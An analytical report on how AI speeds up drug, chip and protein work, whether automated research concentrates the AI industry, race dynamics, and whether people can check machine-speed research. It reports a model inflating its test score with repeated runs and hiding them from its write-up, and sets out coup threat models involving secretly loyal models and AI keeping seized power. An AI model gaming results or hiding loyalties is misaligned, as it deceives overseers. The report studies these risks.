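Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years: three to find and design the molecule, two to test it in cells and animals, six for trials in people and one for the regulator's review. If AI made the first stage instant, the programme would still take nine years, making it only 1.33 times as fast. If AI also made the cell and animal tests unnecessary, the programme would take seven years and be 1.7 times as fast.

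Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months, and the company announced it in February 2021. A journal published the results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients more than four years later, in June 2025. A drug usually needs larger trials after that.

Better drug design could do more by raising the success rate. Only about one in ten drug candidates that enter trials reaches patients. If AI doubled that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even though each medicine still took nine years.

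A more effective drug also needs a smaller trial. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter, which shortens recruitment. But if doctors have to follow each patient for two years, the trial lasts at least two years no matter how few patients it has. Rare or late side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug for a long time.

### Chips

In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. It went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for an advanced custom chip. OpenAI partly credits its own models, but nobody outside the two companies knows how much they helped. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* points out that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier customers' chips.

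The nine months are also less than half of the time from first designs to planned deployment. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), and planned the first deployment for the end of 2026. Faster design does not shorten the manufacturing, laboratory tests and installation that come after tape-out.

The models also made the chip's circuits smaller. They redesigned one multiplier so that it took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes shrank the circuitry of Jalapeño's vector units by about 13 percent and that of its matrix units by about 10 percent, and it confirmed the improvements in finished chips. The whole chip would shrink less, by about 6 percent if these units took up half of its area.

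OpenAI then applied the method to chips made by AMD, one of the main suppliers of AI hardware. The models improved a combined measure of power use, performance and area by up to 14 percent on important parts of AMD's flagship graphics chip. AMD's engineers had already optimised these parts heavily. OpenAI says it made about a year's worth of normal progress in less than five months, which would make this part of the design work at least 2.4 times as fast.

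AMD has included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture. This is better evidence than OpenAI's estimates for its own chip, because AMD is risking its product on the changes. Still, 14 percent was the best result, and the gains on AMD's next main processor were below 10 percent. Circuit design suits AI, as AlphaEvolve's programs did, because software can score each new version quickly and accurately.

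Google's AlphaChip shows how hard it can be to verify such gains. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were at least as good as those engineers took months to produce. Google later used AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips.

In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce AlphaChip and found that commercial software and an older search technique usually did better. Google replied that the team had skipped the step in which AlphaChip learns from earlier chips and had given it far too little computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper, let it stand and published an addendum in 2024.

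The dispute lasted partly because Google had tested AlphaChip on private designs that outsiders could not use. AlphaChip's use in real chips shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what engineers could have produced in the same time with the best commercial software. OpenAI's results also lack that comparison.

### Proteins

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so designing a small protein that binds to a target is a common test of AI in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that general-purpose models can design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one case, a model proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote programs to search for shapes and building blocks that would hold them in place.

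凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences needed to make the proteins and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their target, with at least one success for every target.

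RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, achieved a 19 percent success rate in its original paper. OpenAI's figure, based on 322 designs, has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two experiments may have differed in how they chose designs or how strong the binding had to be.

The difference may also matter less than it seems. If each design has a 10.9 percent chance of working, a laboratory has to test 20 of them for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. At 19 percent, it has to test 11. Laboratories can test 20 designs in one batch, so the better model would save some money but not a round of experiments. This doesn't hold for hard targets, where a success rate of one in a thousand can force a team through several rounds.

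The models did much better when they changed proteins that already worked. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned pieces of five antibody drugs, 179 could still bind.

OpenAI also reports that its newest internal model scored 43.7 percent on MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a given feature, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. The test runs entirely on a computer, so OpenAI's warning about such tests applies. Even a protein that binds well in the laboratory may be unstable, hard to manufacture or harmful to patients. These advances speed up the early part of drug development, which takes three of the 12 years in the example above.

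### Laboratories run by robots

Robots can do some of the building and testing. In a closed loop, an AI system chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one.

A strong result of 2025 came from CRESt, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that looks for new materials. In three months it explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 electrical tests, or about 39 a day. It found a fuel-cell catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, the expensive metal it was meant to improve on. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robot laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, the cost fell by 40 percent.

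There were about 6,000 reactions a round. Robots seem to help mainly by running many experiments at once, since a reaction takes as long for a robot as for a chemist. People still prepared materials and fixed equipment problems.

Rounds of design and testing can be much shorter in electronics. Huxiu describes JARVIS, an AI system that completed the whole loop for a 60 Hz filter on its own. The first version reduced the signal by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its original size. However, a filter is a simple device whose performance an instrument can measure exactly.

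Running experiments faster doesn't help if the laboratory misreads the results, which can happen when measurements are harder to interpret. In 2023 A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the automatic analysis had misidentified them.

### Software as a product

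Even software takes longer to become useful than to write. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding as before.

Some of that coding may have improved the releases. Programmers also write software for themselves or their employers that outsiders never download. But the results fit a process in which people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade customers to use it, and the time customers have to try new programs hasn't grown by 180 percent.

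### Three loops that improve AI

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI could help to produce more AI:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data, which developers can use almost at once.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. The benefit arrives only after factories have produced the new chips.
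- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, and eventually more factories and power stations. This involves the most physical work and has the longest delays.

Past growth gives a rough idea of their speeds. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth rates for three sources of AI progress that roughly match the loops:

| Source of growth | Yearly increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
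| More efficient algorithms | About 3-fold | 8 months |
| More computing per dollar | About 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| More spending on chips | About 2.5-fold | 9 months |

The last row overstates how fast the world can build factories, because AI companies have been buying a growing share of existing production. Once they buy nearly all of it, their supply can grow only as fast as factory capacity.

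Better chip designs can spread quickly when the stock of chips is growing fast. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 percent of the chips at the end of the year are new. A design that lets each chip do 14 percent more work would then raise total computing power by about 10 percent within a year of reaching mass production. If the stock grew by only 10 percent, the same design would add little more than 1 percent.

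The loops can also strengthen each other, as in the economic model of hardware research by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Software is still likely to speed up first, because its rounds of improvement are the shortest.

### Robots that build robots

Better AI could eventually speed up physical work too. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do and how, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, and the whole system doubles in size about once a year. In the third, very small machines copy themselves within days or weeks, as some living things do. The third stage depends on technology that does not exist, and its timing is little more than speculation.

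Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tests the second stage against US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, need ore, electricity and machines, and the makers of those machines need steel. Binder treats robots and computer chips as products that replace workers, and calculates that the whole system could double about once a year if it used its output to build more of itself.

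Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If an economy could manufacture its workers, it could put much more of its output into growth.

Robots would also be cheap compared with wages. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. This leaves out the costs of repairs, electricity and running the AI, but even if they doubled the payback time, it would be only three months.

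The doubling time depends on several assumptions:

| Case | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Nearly all output goes into growth | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Binder's estimate is cautious in one way, because it assumes no new inventions. But all of these figures start from full automation, and rest on the assumption that an AI able to do every remote job could also control machines well enough to do every physical job in the industries that matter. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble boxes, but repairing a chip factory is much harder.

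Production of humanoid robots is also starting from a low base. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important kind each year, and a humanoid needs about six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 robots a year.

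If demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that making more than 15 million would take unusual luck. If each robot did the work of three people, 10 million of them would replace 30 million workers, a small share of the billions who do physical work. These forecasts assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, so production might grow faster if very capable AI managed it. In Binder's own model of the transition, electricity supply takes four years to double and another two to double again.

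Such growth has some precedent. During the Second World War, growth in US production of fighter planes rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, doubling output every eight months. But the country achieved this by converting car factories and moving workers from other industries. A robot economy would have to keep growing after it had used up such reserves.

### Materials, energy, construction and permits

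Raw materials are a weaker limit than they may seem. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even if it became ten times as expensive, it would use only about a tenth of output. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, but coal, gas, solar and nuclear power could replace it. But a new mine can take more than ten years to open, and a shortage of one metal could hold up production long before the world ran out of it.

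Delays of this kind lengthen the doubling time, but by less than the delay itself. Suppose robot factories build new factories fast enough to double their number every year if each new one starts work immediately. If each takes two years to open, the doubling time rises to two years, and if each takes four, it rises to about 2.7 years. Even with the four-year delay, output would grow about 13-fold in a decade, compared with 1,000-fold without a delay.

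Permits are harder to predict because they depend on politics. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make it hard for countries to hold back. A country that waited two years while an equal-sized rival doubled its output every year would end up producing a quarter as much as the rival. This is a good reason to doubt that every country would refuse permits, but some might still restrict building. Voters already block data centres, and an economy that doubled every year would need land for much more than data centres.

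Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people had to do only one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that workers are interchangeable. If the remaining task is maintaining the machines that print chips, lorry drivers would need years of training before they could do it.

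The estimate of one to two years is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It is not much use for predicting what happens in the years before full automation, because the first doublings depend on factories, gears and power lines that people have yet to build.

### What would show physical loops getting shorter

For chips, the most useful measure is the time from the start of design to first use in a data centre. If Jalapeño's successor took one year instead of nearly two, AI would probably be shortening more than the design stage. AMD could also measure AI's contribution directly by randomly assigning similar parts of a chip to engineers with and without OpenAI's models, setting the same deadline and comparing the finished circuits.

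For medicines that AI helped to design, drug companies could publish the time from first human dose to approval and the share that succeed. A shorter time would show that trials themselves were changing, while a higher success rate would show that better design was preventing failed trials. Most trials take years, so neither number can change quickly.

Robot laboratories should report how many rounds of experiments they complete in a month and how many hours people work on each round. Other laboratories should then try to reproduce their best findings. Running more experiments a day would not be enough, as A-Lab's materials showed.

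The clearest early sign of an industrial explosion would be robots doing a growing share of the work in factories that make robots, gear reducers and chips, and new factories opening sooner. Before that happened, sales of humanoid robots could double many times while people were still building them.

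## Whether automated research concentrates the AI industry

Software improves much faster than companies can build chips or factories, so the first developer to automate its research could get far ahead before its rivals can react. They would then have to copy its methods or outspend it. The industry's future structure depends largely on how well those responses work.

### Why a lead might grow

A company with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by hiring excellent researchers. Suppose a newcomer employs as many good researchers as the leader but has only a tenth as many chips. It can have as many good ideas, though it can't test them as quickly. If AI takes over the research, the newcomer will also have only a tenth as many researchers, because its chips determine how many copies of a model it can run.

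The leader's automated researchers may also be better, because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, as CSET's Georgetown workshop found. If the leader waits three months to release each model, a rival that buys access will be working with a model at least three months old.

Better models also bring in revenue that labs can spend on more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By May it had agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about as much computing power as 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware.

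*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) adds a more traditional reason to expect concentration. A developer must spend a great deal to train a frontier model before earning anything from it, while each extra answer costs little. The same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so one developer can spread its costs over many industries. Spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year, and unless profits keep up with that spending, fewer companies can afford to compete.

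Suppose the AI industry earns $100 billion a year before training costs, and each frontier developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training. At most ten developers can cover their costs. If training costs triple each year while earnings double, at most four can after two years.

Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, many of which lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. An important difference is that a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. User data helps improve models, but it isn't the main source of better quality. Smaller companies can also catch up if each extra batch of data adds less than the last.

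They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the company with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. Its lead can keep growing as long as further progress doesn't get harder too quickly. This condition is close to the one for self-sustaining acceleration, which the industry probably doesn't yet meet. A leader that also buys chips faster than its rivals could still extend its lead.

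### When the same lag becomes a bigger gap

A rival can fall further behind in ability even if it stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a rival reaches every level of software efficiency three months after the leader. If efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is about 1.4 times (2^(3/6)) as efficient as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's software is 8 times (2^3) as efficient.

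| Time for efficiency to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead | Lead that gives a 1.4-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 weeks |

If progress becomes six times as fast, the rival has to copy six times as fast to keep the gap constant. That will be hard if copying involves hiring people, negotiating contracts or waiting for the leader to release its model.

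More chips can make up for worse software. If the leader's software advantage is 1.4-fold, a rival with 40 percent more chips can do about as much AI research. If the advantage is 8-fold, the rival needs eight times as many chips. A large company or a government might have that many, but most competitors would not.

The gap may not last. If both companies approach the limits of what software can do, each new doubling takes longer and the same three-month lead matters less. But even a temporary advantage may be enough to win most customers or, in the worst case, to seize power.

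### How rivals catch up

Competitors have caught up quickly before. When Korinek and Vipra first wrote about the industry in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A little over a year later, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In a test where users compared two models' answers without set criteria, OpenAI's best model would have beaten Google's only about 55 percent of the time.

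Competition also helped customers. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. But the developer needs access to the stronger model, so it can't distill one that the owner keeps for internal use. If the owner waits three months before releasing a model and distillation takes another two, the copy is ready five months after the original.

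Ideas also spread when researchers publish them or change employers. Korinek and Vipra note that new companies often have to hire people from the market leaders and pay them extra to move. Publication has declined since ChatGPT appeared, and automation could mean that fewer ideas spread through job changes too. If AI does most of the detailed work, fewer employees may know enough about it to reproduce it elsewhere. Hanson's argument that shared innovation keeps firms close together depends on ideas continuing to spread in these ways.

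Open-weight models let anyone start from a nearly up-to-date system without paying to train it. Automation could then let a small team do work that used to take hundreds of engineers. Some new companies, such as Recursive Superintelligence, exist to automate AI research.

Sakana AI has set up a laboratory in Tokyo with the same aim and argues that self-improving AI can run on a national computing budget. One of its systems solved difficult optimisation problems with only 150 attempts and found a better way to balance the work inside a type of language model. This is good evidence that a small company can find useful methods, but not that it could afford to train a frontier model with them. A larger rival could also use the same methods on more chips. One of Sakana AI's best-known results is first place in a programming contest with 804 human participants, which it credits partly to "massive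 inference-time scaling", a technique that takes a lot of computing.

### Who has the chips

No AI developer is close to controlling most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the operational total at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

However, the computing power of the two leading independent companies has been growing faster than the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's rose from the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million (90 percent range 1.25 to 2.19 million) a year later. Anthropic's rose from about 209,000 to more than 1 million. The world's total only tripled over the same year.

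Suppose the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their supply every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than chip production. That limit would slow the loop from revenue to chips, but by then the two companies would have most of the world's supply.

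OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These owners could favour their own models or demand a larger share of the profits. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed deals with Google, Amazon and others, which makes that harder.

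Nvidia may have had even more power over the industry, with an estimated 98 percent of the market for data centre graphics chips in early 2024. AI development could therefore stay competitive while a few suppliers take much of the profit.

Investors have given the leading AI companies large sums to buy chips. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it insisted that its investors not back its rivals, according to Korinek and Vipra. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The cost of competing has also risen quickly. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic would double its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. A newcomer without large revenue would struggle to raise that much.

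### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can test them. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best ones trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index (ECI). For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. If doubling training compute adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the closed models' lead grew from the equivalent of about 2.9 times as much effective compute to about 3.4 times.

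The change is small and may only reflect when particular models were released. But it suggests that open-weight models stopped catching up during a year in which AI took over much more of the research at leading companies.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The UK's institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for October.

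Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The German broadcaster DW reports that China's lag behind the United States has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, despite US limits on its access to advanced chips and amid accusations of intellectual property theft. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the comparison probably favors Kimi K3.

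*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities they have matched. Even when the lag is short, the difference in ability can be large. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a combined index in June, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

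All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If a leader uses its next model internally for two months, a follower that appears to be four months behind is actually six months behind. The evidence so far shows a few leaders with close followers, but not how close those followers are to the models the leaders use for research.

### Races and safety

Close competition also has dangers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety.

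In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the project succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. When μ is large, skill matters much more for winning than taking risks does.

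A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the point at which no team would benefit from changing its own safety level. Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the lower safety only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when s × e ÷ μ = 1/n, which gives

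s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
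| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. When everyone knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety.

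Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

The model gives good reason to think that a comfortable lead can leave room for caution. But it assumes that the leader wants safety once it is sure of winning, and a real leader might use that room to go faster instead. It also assumes one race with one winner and no laws, whereas several developers have already released similar AI models and kept competing. The percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates of the real risk.

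The model also treats every safe project as a success, whoever controls it. If all the teams merged, the danger from racing would disappear, but the merged project's leaders would have no rivals to restrain them.

### What a few people could do with an automated workforce

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take control of a country. In the past, anyone who tried to seize power needed many soldiers, officials and other helpers, who could refuse or warn others, but AI could replace these people. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) is about the paper.

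If each person asked to join a plot independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 percent with 1,000 people and 90 percent with ten. Real conspirators influence each other, so the exact numbers mean little, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to hide.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and governments might then use those models in their armed forces. A company or government might also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

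Automated research makes the last two easier. If AI designs and trains the next model, fewer employees have a chance to notice a hidden loyalty, and a compromised model could pass that loyalty to its successors. Rapid progress could also turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with similar technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power, and that political elites could use a temporary advantage to capture institutions.

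A sudden military takeover by an AI company is unlikely today because armies still depend on people, and factories have made far too few robots to replace them. That dependence is a weaker safeguard against a leader who already commands the army and needs AI only to replace officials who might object. It would also be weaker if a future army relied heavily on autonomous weapons.

Other companies and governments could use their own AI to detect and resist a coup. This is a strong safeguard while several of them have similar abilities, but it would fail if one got far enough ahead of the rest. Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a coup. That protects against users, but much less against someone who controls the training and can remove the refusal.

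The plotters would take a large risk themselves. Someone who replaced human supporters with AI would have few people left to control the AI, which might keep the power it had won. That risk might deter a cautious person. But many people in history have taken enormous risks to gain power, and a failed attempt of this kind could leave AI in control instead.

Concentration in the AI industry could be dangerous even without a coup. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do all work, the market for AI would be the whole economy, and a company that dominated it would have enormous political influence even if it broke no laws. They suggest requiring companies to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best models. Both measures would help rivals keep up, but they could also spread dangerous abilities and bring back the close race that Armstrong and colleagues warn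 about. The case for having fewer developers is therefore weak unless outsiders can limit what those developers do.

### Signs that the leaders are pulling away

The gap in ability would be a better warning sign than the lag in months. If open-weight models stayed four months behind but the gap on Epoch AI's index grew from 8 to 16 points, the leaders' advantage in effective compute would rise from about 3.4 times to about 12 times. Researchers should also track the gap between the first and third developers, since a single company could pull away while the other leaders stayed close together.

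Leading developers could make these comparisons much more useful by reporting how capable their best internal model is and how long they use each model internally before releasing it. A growing delay would be worrying because rivals can't buy access to an unreleased model or learn from its outputs. The delay might also come from more careful safety testing, so developers would need to explain it.

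How concentrated chips become depends mainly on whether the leading companies' computing power grows faster than the world's. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep quadrupling theirs while the world total triples, their combined share will pass 40 percent around the middle of 2028. It would also matter if more companies rented their data centres to a competitor, as xAI has.

Prices and new entrants are better evidence than market share of whether a company has too much power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that an efficient company can win a large share of a competitive market, so a large share alone would not prove that a company had too much power. Rivals would no longer constrain a leader much if it could raise its prices for a year without losing many customers and no new company could repeat xAI's rise to the top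 three.

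## Whether people can check research done at machine speed

A developer needs to know what its own AI systems are doing, whether or not it has close rivals. If those systems produce more code and experiments than its staff can review, people may lose track of the work while remaining formally in charge.

People control research in three ways. They set goals, such as making training cheaper. They approve actions, such as adding new code or starting a large training run. They also understand whether a method works, why it works and where it might fail. A company can keep some of this control while losing the rest. For example, a manager might choose every project and approve every change without knowing how the resulting system works.

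People seem to be losing their understanding of the research before they lose control of it. People at Anthropic still set the goals, and when Claude leads a task, a person still approves the output. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the person doesn't have to understand what Claude did. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but staff now have to ask one copy of a model to read another copy's output.

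These are individual remarks, so they don't show how common the habit is. But Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

A loss of understanding weakens the other kinds of control. Someone who can't follow a change can only trust it or reject it. People also get worse at setting goals, because they choose the next project based on the results of the last one. In Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method, GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its score with repeated runs and didn't mention them in its write-up. A manager who read only the write-up might have assigned more chips to a method that barely worked.

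People don't need to understand every detail of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents to modern programming languages, which hide the machine's basic instructions. Giving up that detail let programmers write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended. But the tools that translate those languages rarely make mistakes, and research agents are not yet that dependable.

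### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs.

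Automated review may not catch enough bugs to offset the growth in code. The typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code as in 2024. If bugs per line and the thoroughness of human review had stayed the same, and the automated reviewer caught a third of the bugs that people missed, about 5.3 times as many bugs would get through as in 2024. To return to the 2024 level, the reviewer would have to catch seven out of every eight bugs that people missed.

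Anthropic's staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year earlier. Claude may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be watching it less closely. Bodkin and colleagues note that intervention rates can't show whether staff understand the code or only react when something fails.

The most detailed evidence on review comes from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

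The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by giving more of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

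Because the total grew so much, the amount of code that nobody looked at rose faster than these percentages suggest. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were about 310 in April 2026:

| Human review | Earlier period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no human reviewed therefore rose about ninefold, and approvals without comment nearly tripled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

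Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, perhaps because AI caught errors that people used to catch. But He and colleagues warn that reversals are a poor measure of outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools.

Errors in AI research may be harder to notice than errors in business software. Customers complain when a customer service program breaks, but a bug that lets test questions into a model's training data raises the model's score, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for a problem. Review is also declining in AI projects. In leading open-source ones, Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line, with a far lower rate of comments on code from automated accounts.

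### What people see of 30,000 agents

About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to 杨's Chinese news report *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. The company relies on automatic monitoring. One system checks actions before agents carry them out and can block them. Another reads transcripts of finished work and flags those that need a closer look.

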